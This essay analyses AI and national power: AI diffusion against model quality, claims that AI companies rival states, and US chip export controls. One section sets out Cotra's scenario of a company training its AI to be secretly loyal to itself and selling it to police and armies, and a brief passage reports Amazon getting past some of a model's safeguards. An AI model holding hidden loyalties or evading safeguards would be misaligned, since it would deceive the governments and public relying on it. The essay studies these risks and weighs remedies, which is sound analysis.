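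Ding nonetheless forecasts that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, because software skills are more widespread there and its businesses have adopted more digital technology. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview with Ding, presents this as a challenge to mainstream accounts, which rate China's ability to spread technology much higher. Ding criticises Washington for focusing on stopping inventions from leaking to China, and warns it against turning away Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers. Amodei's emphasis on denying China chips is very different, although a government could deny chips and still admit students.

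### From a model to measurable strength

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who acknowledge Ding's influence, published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but slow to arrive. When Narayanan presented the work at a World Bank conference, he said AI would transform society "over decades".

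Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists four steps in their account. Developers train a better model (invention) and build it into a product (innovation). People and firms choose to use the product (adoption), and organisations, laws and habits change to suit it (diffusion). Jotwell, a site where law professors review one another's work, gives the example of a new language model that becomes a legal research tool, which someone then has to persuade law firms to adopt. For a state, there is a further step, in which the reorganised army or economy has to achieve something it could not achieve before.

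Each step can cause delay. Suppose an army wants AI to plan deliveries of spare parts, and a company has already trained a model that can do it. The product still has to run on classified networks and resist enemies who try to deceive it, a danger Horowitz thinks is greater for military than for civilian software. It also has to be reliable. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that recommends measuring the reliability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags behind. If an agent got each step right 95 percent of the time, its errors were independent and nobody corrected them, it would finish a twenty-step job without a mistake only about 36 percent of the time.

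Next, the supply officers have to use the product for work that matters. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, and warned that "deployment is not diffusion," because people with access to AI don't necessarily use it much. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors reported using AI, including software that transcribes dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

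Reorganising the army around the new tool is probably the slowest step. If AI produces a delivery plan in a minute but a colonel approves plans only at a weekly meeting, the parts arrive no sooner. Fortune (2025) reports that many corporate AI projects stall this way, because managers add AI to existing routines and leave it unclear who is accountable for the results. Pruet and colleagues compare this to early electrification, when factory owners replaced one central source of mechanical power with another. The larger gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

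Several of the security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, said that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process" rather than the technology. He compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to someone sitting before a "bounteous feast" whose "jaw is wired shut". Another interviewee said that leaders had enough information about AI but had a "visceral belief gap", which suggests that they need to try the systems themselves as well as read about them.

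Even a reorganised army may be no stronger. Better delivery plans are of little use if the army is short of trucks, and Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it back. Rivals also adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that competitors' gains can cancel out in law and science, and the same could happen to two armies that both improve their supply planning. To know whether their army has become stronger, commanders would have to compare it with the enemy's, for example by counting the aircraft each side has ready to fly.

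### A better model or wider use

Wider use can make up for a weaker model. Suppose two states of equal size each have 100 tasks suited to AI. State A has the better model, which adds one unit of value per task, but its institutions use it in only 20 tasks. State B's model adds four-fifths as much value per task, but its institutions use it in 50. State A gains 20 units of value, while State B gains 40.

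| | Value added per task | Tasks that use AI | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 1.0 | 20 | 20 |
| State B | 0.8 | 50 | 40 |

State B gains twice as much as State A, even with a worse model. To catch up, A would have to use AI in 40 tasks or double the value its model adds to each task. B stays ahead as long as its model is more than 40 percent as good as A's. That is a wide margin if models improve gradually and rivals follow closely. But if AI research accelerates as Amodei expects, the model of a rival three years behind might well fall below 40 percent of the leader's, and the rival's wider use of AI would no longer make up for the gap.

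The tasks may also differ in value. Suppose 20 of them are each worth three times as much as an ordinary task, and A uses AI only in those, for a gain of 60. If B uses AI in the same 20 tasks and in 30 ordinary ones, it gains 0.8 × (60 + 30), or 72, which is still more than A. If all 50 of B's tasks are ordinary, it gains only 40. A state that uses AI in a few high-value tasks can therefore gain more than one that uses it in many ordinary tasks.

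The calculation also assumes that a model four-fifths as good brings four-fifths of the benefit. That is roughly plausible for translating documents or scheduling repairs, but not for a direct contest. An attacker with a slightly weaker AI may get nothing from trying to break into a well-defended network. Planning can work the same way, because an army that looks almost far enough ahead to see a trap still falls into it. Wide adoption should matter most for economic growth and for the routine work of armed forces. In a few narrow contests, such as codebreaking or finding submarines, the best model could matter more.

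### Agents that do the work of adoption

The example so far has treated a model's quality and the extent of its use as independent, but a better model might also be easier to adopt. An AI agent could write the software that connects a model to an old database, clean up the data, train the staff and draft the safety documents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of research on the subject, traces this argument to Aschenbrenner, who thought that advanced systems might learn on the job and solve the problems that delayed their deployment. On this view, the slow spread of electricity is a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread, because electric motors could not reorganize the factories that used them. If better agents raised State A's use of AI from 20 tasks to 40, A would catch up with B.

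Wei and Solingen ask Ding whether AI might drive its own spread by replacing workers quickly, but he does not address this in his reply. The question matters for his theory because countries have needed many trained engineers to fit each new technology to each workplace. If AI agents did that work, a country with few engineers but plenty of computing power could catch up, and skill infrastructure would matter less.

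Some evidence suggests that AI is spreading unusually fast. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), published by a company that sells AI, says that 40 percent of American employees use AI at work, twice the share in 2023, and that AI reached levels of use in two years that the internet took about five years to reach. The report also finds that use is concentrated in a few regions and a few kinds of task. The 40 percent figure is consistent with people adopting easy uses quickly and the rest slowly.

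Narayanan and Kapoor have an example that supports both sides. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. They offer this as proof that people are slow to take up new capabilities. Yet they also report that use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the appropriate model automatically. A change to the product removed a barrier that had looked like human habit. Agents could presumably remove many more such barriers.

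Their main reply is that some barriers to adoption lie outside the technology. Before a hospital can let AI prescribe drugs, the law has to change and it has to be settled who is liable when a patient dies, and a better model does not resolve either issue. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the mid-twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. As of September 2025, OpenAI was also sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models, which suggests that the models could not yet provide that help themselves.

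How much agents shorten the delay therefore depends on what causes it. Suppose a ministry needs ten years to adopt AI fully: six for technical work and training, and four for laws, budgets and decisions about who is in charge. If agents do the technical work and training ten times faster, the total falls to 4.6 years. Even faster agents would save at most another seven months.

The remaining four years are not fixed. A company that reorganises too slowly can lose its customers to a new one built around AI from the start. An army usually has no such competitor until a war begins, but a government at war can suspend rules that took years to write. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on AI's power are outside the technology "and should be", so their view is partly advice to societies, which a rival need not follow. A state willing to let unreliable agents make military decisions could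 adopt AI sooner than a careful one, and might gain an advantage or suffer a disaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that, whereas Amodei thinks it may be near. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that if AI advances as much as he expects, nobody can treat it as a normal technology. In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the *AI 2027* team published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, but the two sides still disagreed. The *AI 2027* team members expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual growth from year to year. In June 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were still describing AI as "transformative but normal technology".

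Self-improving AI could also reduce how much adoption a state needs. Horowitz allows that nuclear weapons may be an exception to his pattern, because they were so destructive that they changed the balance of power almost regardless of how armies organised themselves. The United States did not have to spread nuclear physics through its economy first. If AI in one laboratory designed a weapon of comparable effect, the state that controlled it would still have to build and test the weapon and train people to use it, but a few factories and military units might be enough.

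## The view that AI companies are becoming powers comparable to states

Governments directed the scientists who built the first nuclear weapons, but private companies build the leading AI models. If AI ever helps design a weapon as decisive as the atomic bomb, it will probably do so on a company's computers. Some writers conclude that these companies are becoming powers in their own right, and that governments will have to bargain with them much as they bargain with one another.

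### Sovereignty over digital space

The best-known version of this view comes from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who published the essay "The Technopolar Moment" in Foreign Affairs in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. He summarizes his argument in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* States, each sovereign over its own territory, have dominated world affairs for nearly 400 years. But people now do much of their working, paying, arguing and dating online, on platforms that a few companies built and own. Those companies write the rules there, and their algorithms shape what people see and believe. Bremmer calls this sovereignty over digital space, and he expects the companies to gain power from it as more of life moves online.

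Bremmer's main example is the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Without government orders, Facebook and Twitter swiftly removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google banned Parler, a social network that the rioters had used. Bremmer also points out that when Russian hackers broke into American agencies, Microsoft discovered them before the National Security Agency did.

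GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer's update of May 2025, describes how Elon Musk's SpaceX kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion of 2022 by sending terminals for its Starlink satellite network. Months later, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea so that sea drones could attack Russian ships. He refused, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. Bremmer thinks AI has since widened the companies' lead over governments because only a few companies have enough data, compute and talent to build it, and because any rules for today's models would be out of date before they took effect.

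Daniel Drezner, who reviewed Ding's book, had already called the idea "bonkers". In *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing* (2022), he lists cases in which states got their way. The Chinese government blocked the sale of TikTok to an American buyer, and an insider said it would rather destroy the company than give up its algorithm. The US government restricted chip exports to China even though this hurt Apple and Intel. Musk, who had just bought Twitter, had little choice but to comply with European rules for online platforms. Drezner accepts that large companies can have some power for a generation or two, but he thinks capital depends on the state at least as much as the reverse.

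Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations at Harvard, argues that states still hold power over companies. In an article that Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) quotes at length, he says that companies have limited liability and legal personhood only because governments granted them. States also control the legitimate use of force. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not get the chips it needed because a government had decided to block the sales.

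Bremmer concedes much of this, writing that corporations are creations of the state and that their servers stand on territory where states enforce the law. By 2025 he also thought that some technology leaders had gone from wanting to escape the state to trying to capture it, partly because AI cannot grow without state support. This damages the comparison between companies and states, because a company that has to capture a government to get what it wants is not much like a government.

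The two lists of cases differ mostly in which states the companies dealt with. SpaceX had far more power over Ukraine, which was fighting for survival and had no other satellite network, than Apple had over Washington. The examples therefore support a narrower claim than Bremmer's: a technology company can have structural power over a state that cannot replace its product.

### What an AI company can do to a government

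Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, says in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI companies could use such power by setting standards before governments do, denying weaker states access to their products, and taking advantage of knowing more than regulators.

A company that sets a technical or safety standard can limit what a government can regulate later. American railways set a comparable standard on 18 November 1883, when they replaced many local times with four time zones. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, uses this as an example of corporate power in the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century period of rapid American industrial growth. Congress wrote the zones into law only in 1918, when they were already in general use. If the leading AI companies all test their models in the same way for years, a legislature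 may likewise find it easier to adopt their tests than to invent its own.

Denying access is a cruder method. Segal thinks a company might cut a weaker state off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation, though he presents this as a possibility, not something AI companies have done. The pressure on the state would depend on its alternatives. A country whose hospitals and tax office run on one company's model would have a serious problem, but it might switch to a rival's model or an open-weight one. The company would also lose a customer and alarm its other customers.

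AI companies already know more than governments about what their models can do. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Mythos Preview because of what it could do to other people's software, and showed it to the US government and certain companies. It later released Fable, a version with more safeguards. According to the column *Battle with Anthropic is the start of a new conflict* (2026) in the Oman Observer, Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a customer, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the White House learned of this from a report. The government therefore relied on one company to find out what another company's product could do.

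Segal attributes the imbalance partly to money. The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, while private AI investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first excludes military research and the second includes much besides research. Still, defence spending would have to be enormous to close the gap. Segal's account applies mainly to American companies. He writes that in China there is little question that the Communist Party is in command.

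In June 2026 the leaders of the G7 invited AI executives to a working lunch at Évian-les-Bains, France. President Trump sat between Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Amodei sat beside the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Altman also met privately with many of the leaders, who told him they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners. Axios' *New global order* reports that the leaders treated the executives "as peers" and concludes that their companies are now equivalent to nation-states.

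The executives' own remarks were more modest. Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He asked for an international forum to agree on standards for testing AI, and said OpenAI was an American company and would obey American law. Amodei urged the democracies to "resist the temptation to splinter". Hassabis wanted a standards body led by the United States. He also said people would one day look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity", where the singularity is a point at which AI changes human life beyond recognition.

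The AI executives' seats at the lunch are weak evidence that their companies are equal to states. The invitations show that the leaders wanted something from their guests, but the head of the business software company Salesforce was also there, seated next to Macron, and nobody considers Salesforce comparable to a state. Less than a week before Anthropic's Amodei had lunch with the Trump administration, an order from that administration had led his company to switch off its two newest models.

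### States, the East India Company and the trusts

In his June essay, Amodei compares AI companies with older companies that captured the state or took on some of its characteristics, citing the East India Company and the Gilded Age. The East India Company, an English trading company founded in 1600, came to govern much of India. The American trusts of the Gilded Age, which dominated industries such as oil and steel, had great influence over the government but did not govern anyone.

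| | East India Company at its height | Gilded Age trusts and railways | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Ruled much of India | Owned land under American law | Own or rent data centres under national laws |
| Armed force | Its own army | Hired guards | None, though some models can attack software |
| Taxation | Taxed its Indian subjects | None | None |
| Legal authority | Governed under a British charter | Contracts, and influence over politicians | Contracts and terms of use |
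| Revenue | Trade and taxes | Sales and freight charges | Sales, with heavy reliance on investors |
| Others' dependence | Subjects could not choose another ruler | Some customers had only one supplier | High for the industry, lower for any one company |

No frontier AI company has a territory, an army or the power to tax. Bremmer would answer that digital space is the companies' territory, but a government can seize a data centre or cut its electricity, and the company has no armed force to resist with. The closest thing these companies have to a weapon is a model such as Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit flaws in software. Such a model might do a state serious harm, but it could not hold physical territory against the police.

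Revenue is a poor measure of how much a company resembles a state. After 1765 the East India Company collected taxes in Bengal from people who had never bought anything from it, whereas a customer who dislikes ChatGPT can stop paying. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) describes OpenAI's revenue as "relatively small" compared with the huge amounts of compute it buys. A company with such a gap has to keep persuading investors that it will earn enough later. Governments borrow too, but they can raise taxes to repay their lenders.

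The comparison between AI companies and states is weakest on legal authority, as Tsiporah Fried shows in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. A contract that lets a supplier suspend service during a military operation might give it what Fried calls "a de facto veto over state action". The Pentagon feared this in its dispute with Anthropic. But a contract is binding only because courts enforce it, and a government can override it by law. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic publicly disputed the government's reasons but complied, disabling both models for everyone because it could not tell users' nationalities in real time. The government lifted the restrictions some weeks later, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to stronger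 safeguards and early government access to future models.

In an encyclical on AI that May, Pope Leo XIV accepted that private companies now have resources beyond those of many governments, but called for "discrediting the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern." Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's presentation and agreed that developers alone cannot set the ethical limits of their systems, because money and competition influence them.

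The companies come closest to states in how much others depend on them. When the two Anthropic models became unavailable overnight in June, a French government advisory council called it "the materialization of the kill switch" that Europeans had long feared. But the US government, rather than the company, was behind the cutoff. A European ministry that uses an American model therefore depends on that government as well as on the company. The Oman Observer column takes the episode as a warning to every other country that the US government will control the switch.

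Users also depend less on any single AI company than they appear to. A nineteenth-century farmer with only one railway line nearby had to pay what the railway charged, but most users of Claude could switch to a rival's model, though switching would be much harder for the Pentagon. Governments depend on the industry as a whole, but its companies do not act together.

Frontier AI companies therefore resemble the railways much more than the East India Company, because they set standards and supply something that others need but don't rule anyone. Governments eventually curbed the power of both kinds of company. The British Crown took over the East India Company's role in India in 1858, and the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of the oil trust Standard Oil in 1911. But the East India Company went on governing for 85 years after Parliament began to regulate it in 1773. If AI advances as fast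 as Amodei expects, governments will have to act much faster.

### Executives on their own power

The people who run AI companies often say that they have, or will soon have, too much power. In February 2026 Amodei told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident", as Angelo reports. In his June essay he went further and doubted that anyone could safely entrust AI entirely to either companies or governments. He wants AI companies to divide power internally more than other companies do, and gives the example of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. In September he said that it had "always been very strange that this technology is being built by a private company" (transcribed by the journalist Aaron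 Rupar, 2026), and that the government and the public needed a stake.

Altman has made similar statements. In April 2026 he wrote that either "a small handful of companies" would hold power in the future or people would hold it in a decentralised way, and that he much preferred the second. He repeated the worry in an August podcast, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). By September he was naming concentration of power as one of two dangers that could derail AI progress, along with loss of control over AI itself (Revell, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*, 2026).

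The newest statements date from 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development the same day. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Landymore finds Altman's concern comical because Altman runs one of the companies that could slow down.

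Others find this view self-serving, because an executive who warns that a product may soon rival governments is also promoting it to investors and customers. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, argues that Amodei's proposals could lead to regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. Anthropic can afford independent safety tests and a large compliance department, but a start-up with ten employees can't. Restrictions on open-weight models would also push their users towards companies like Anthropic.

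The rules Amodei proposes would weigh more heavily on some of Anthropic's competitors than on Anthropic. He wants mandatory testing only for models above a compute threshold, which would probably exempt most ten-person start-ups but not a well-funded newcomer. He also wants developers of advanced models to protect their trained parameters from theft, which is hard to reconcile with publishing them.

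Critics of OpenAI complain of nearly the opposite. When it published a paper in April 2026 on how to prepare society for superintelligence, some dismissed its ideas as a cover for what Goldman's Fortune article *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) calls "regulatory nihilism". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* observes that Altman planned to decentralise power by giving everybody access to AI, which OpenAI sells. The plan did not mention a variety of competing providers. The November statement partly fills this gap by saying that competition helps to prevent concentration of power.

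"Warning about risks is not in our commercial interest," Amodei told Kamath, and in June he rejected the view, popular in the industry, that AI merely needs better marketing. His statements don't settle whether the warnings help Anthropic commercially, because a warning can put off some customers and impress others.

A claim can be true even when the speaker has a motive for making it. Drug companies profit from saying that their drugs work, and many of the drugs do work. But the motive reduces how much a listener can learn from the claim. Suppose an executive would call the company's AI a rival to governments with 95 percent probability if that were true and 90 percent if it were false. A listener who thought the claim 50 percent likely should then raise that to only about 51 percent. Actions that have a downside for the people taking them are better evidence. Washington angered its allies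 by restricting two models, so it presumably thought the models mattered. Anthropic's six-week delay is also stronger evidence than a speech, though the company benefits from the delay because it markets itself as careful.

### Cotra's argument that a company could overpower nations

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra is concerned less with what the companies can do now than with what the leading one might do if AI research suddenly accelerates. Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), an essay published that June, has four main steps:

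1. People will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Developers already use it to find and repair the software flaws that other AI can discover. Auditors, police forces and armies may come to need it too.
2. The top companies are now within a few months of one another. Once AI can do AI research about as well as people can, the leader's small advantage could compound, as it might between states.
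3. The leader's AI might become so capable that neither human institutions nor any other company's AI could defend against it. People would then have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude.
4. The company could use this position against a government.

Cotra describes two ways the company could take the last step. It might train its AI to be loyal to the company or its chief executive and then sell it to the police and the army, so that the government would in effect be staffed by double agents. Or it might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. She thinks there is a "good chance" that a small lead would grow very large and calls the development of such weapons "plausible", though both depend on how fast AI improves.

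The first step is well supported, at least for software, but the third is more doubtful. A defender does not always need an AI as good as the attacker's, because fixing a known flaw is often easier than finding it, and an operator can take a vital system off the network without any AI. These defenses help little against flaws that only the attacker has found, or in an economy that cannot run offline.

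The fourth step is harder for a company than for a state. A company building drones in secret would need factories, deliveries and hundreds of employees who kept quiet, all within reach of the police. Secret loyalties and cyberweapons are more worrying because they would be easier to hide, and the government might not know there was anything to stop. According to Fried, an executive order of 2 June 2026 requires American companies to give the government access to their newest models before releasing them to the public. The order would seem not to cover a model that a company never intended to release.

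Cotra's first remedy for this gap is to require companies to sell to anyone whatever models they use internally, so that no company could have the best AI to itself. But some models are dangerous to sell. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because it could break into software, and under Cotra's rule the company would have had to offer it to everyone or stop using it.

Her second remedy is to require that companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them to have some other loyalty. This deals directly with the double agents, but doesn't settle what a model should do when the laws of two countries conflict, or when a government changes the law to give itself more power. Both remedies need an outside body that checks whether companies comply and understands the models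 well enough not to be fooled.

Cotra considers the option of keeping several companies evenly matched, which is roughly what OpenAI hopes competition will do. She prefers her own remedies because a closer race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe, and because nobody knows how to keep the companies evenly matched.

A commenter, Nate Sharpe, asked why companies should not stop before AI matches human researchers, so that the choice between these remedies never arises. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a very weak version of this, because it would slow each round of improvement without preventing any, and it binds only Anthropic.

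Another reader, Linch, thought Cotra was worried about the wrong danger. Linch expected that long before a company could overpower the United States, the US government would probably nationalise it in part or in full, and the president's officials would decide which models to release and what values to train into them. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty*, an essay from a Liechtenstein economics foundation, argues that governments have already begun to take control of AI companies in this way, because they will not accept private autonomy where military power and national security are at stake. The US government's conduct in June fits Linch's prediction better than Cotra's. Linch did not present nationalisation as good news, and a model trained to obey the president would be no safer for everyone else than one trained to obey a chief executive.

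## The view of governments that AI is a national asset to secure and direct

Most governments with an AI strategy have so far tried to steer private companies rather than take them over. They treat chips, data centres and models much as earlier governments treated oil and steel, as things a strong country needs and an enemy might withhold. The United States, which has more AI computing power than any other country, also wants to be able to withhold these from others. China wants to do without foreign suppliers, and smaller powers want to depend less on both.

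### The American plan for dominance

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with President Trump's statement that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its introduction, quoted in Asia Times, describes a race in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Strange's term for the ability to set such standards is structural power, which she distinguished from resources such as the economic and military benefits.

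Under the *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025), the administration wants American companies to sell allies everything from chips and models to applications and standards. A country whose tax office runs on American models and chips can't easily switch to Chinese ones. The administration says it wants to keep allies from becoming dependent on its rivals, but if the policy works, those allies will depend on the United States instead. The administration mainly asks partners for security measures and cooperation on export controls, whereas Amodei's coalition would require its members to reject AI-powered repression.

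Other parts of the plan are closer to Ding's view than to Amodei's. The administration says slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, is holding back AI's potential. It wants the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare AI adoption by the security services of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries. It also wants the Pentagon to sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to their computing in a national emergency.

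The government has been more cautious about directing the companies that build frontier models. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the National Security Agency to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. This early access is voluntary, although Fried describes it as a requirement, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days after the order, the government nonetheless made Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models, so it evidently has other ways to compel a company.

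### How chip controls are meant to produce power

Export controls are Washington's most direct attempt to use its position in the supply chain to gain power over another state. They depend on the United States and its allies making things that China cannot yet make for itself, such as ASML's chipmaking machines and the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia.

TSMC is Taiwanese and ASML is Dutch, so Washington also needs ways to restrict what foreign companies sell. One is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology. In the Action Plan, the administration proposes using this rule and tariffs against allies whose companies sell China goods that American companies may not sell it.

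In October 2022 the US government banned the sale to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, as CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* explains. Separate controls on chipmaking machines make it harder for China to produce substitutes. With fewer and worse chips, Chinese companies will probably train weaker models and run fewer copies of them, and China's army and economy will probably gain less from AI. The US government can also offer to relax the controls in return for concessions.

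It is hard for a government to both withhold chips and bargain with them, and American policy has moved between the two. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to judge case by case whether to license sales to China of chips like Nvidia's H200, instead of presuming it would refuse. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sales must not delay orders from American customers, shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half of its shipments to users in the United States, and an American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the bureau's head pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

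Few chips shipped at first. The American conditions required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told Chinese companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad, according to the newsletter AI Central. As of April, Nvidia had earned nothing from selling H200s to China. It sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

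On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened the controls. American companies already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had reminded exporters in May. But a Chinese firm could still rent chips in someone else's data centre. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models this way. The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to find out who owns or controls their customers. It also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

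### Whether the controls work

China is short of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading designer of them, will make 1.5 million in 2026, with as much combined computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's 2026 output will equal about 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power.

Huawei's worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and that the stockpile will run out this year. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

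Nvidia was ahead of Huawei before the controls began, so the controls can't have caused the whole gap. Manufacturing costs are better evidence of their effect. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines and has to print fine circuits with older ones. According to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, and its share of usable chips is reportedly about a third of TSMC's.

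Another way to measure the strength of the controls is to estimate the effect of lifting them. CFR calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so these chips would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year. The calculation assumes that Chinese companies would buy the chips, but Beijing was discouraging them from doing so.

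Despite the shortage, a Chinese company might be able to train a frontier model. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. That gap is much smaller than the one in production, partly because China has bought, smuggled and stockpiled foreign chips. CSIS argued that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one laboratory. It judged that China had enough to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips.

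A country needs far more chips than that to serve hundreds of millions of users, equip an army or run millions of AI researchers. The controls therefore probably limit how many copies of a good model China can run more than they keep it from building one. That limit is serious if Amodei is right that power will come from the number of copies, but it matters much less if a few excellent copies are enough to break a code or design a weapon.

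The chip export controls may also help China's chip industry in the long run. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) argues that they undermine their own purpose by strengthening Beijing's commitment to making its own chips. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that domestic producers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

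That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because cutting off imports raises the domestic share even if domestic production doesn't grow. Suppose a country buys eight foreign chips and two of its own. If imports fall to two, the domestic share rises from 20 to 50 percent. But some of the growth is real, since Huawei is on course to make almost twice as many chips in 2026 as in 2025. Miller concludes in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* that the controls have given the United States a commanding lead in important respects, but is unsure whether that lead will last.

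So far the controls have denied China resources, but there is little evidence that they have changed what the Chinese government does. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and China agreed to buy more American farm products, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But Washington had just tightened the controls, and the dispute over chips remained unresolved after the meeting, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Nothing suggests that China agreed to these terms because of the chip controls. China may even have influenced Washington, because Trump had agreed to H200 sales after an earlier summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia.

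### China's emphasis on use and self-reliance

In 2017 China adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, as Vision of Humanity's *AI Cold War* recounts. Its current policy, AI Plus, is mostly about putting AI to use. In an August 2025 guideline, China's cabinet set targets of more than 70 percent uptake for AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The asset manager Aberdeen Investments says that China wants to use existing tools to strengthen its vast manufacturing industry, while American companies are pursuing artificial general intelligence.

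The Chinese Communist Party's proposals for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan call for extending AI Plus across the economy and taking extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in technologies such as chips. On this view, AI makes a country powerful by making its industry more productive, provided that foreigners cannot cut off its supply of such technologies.

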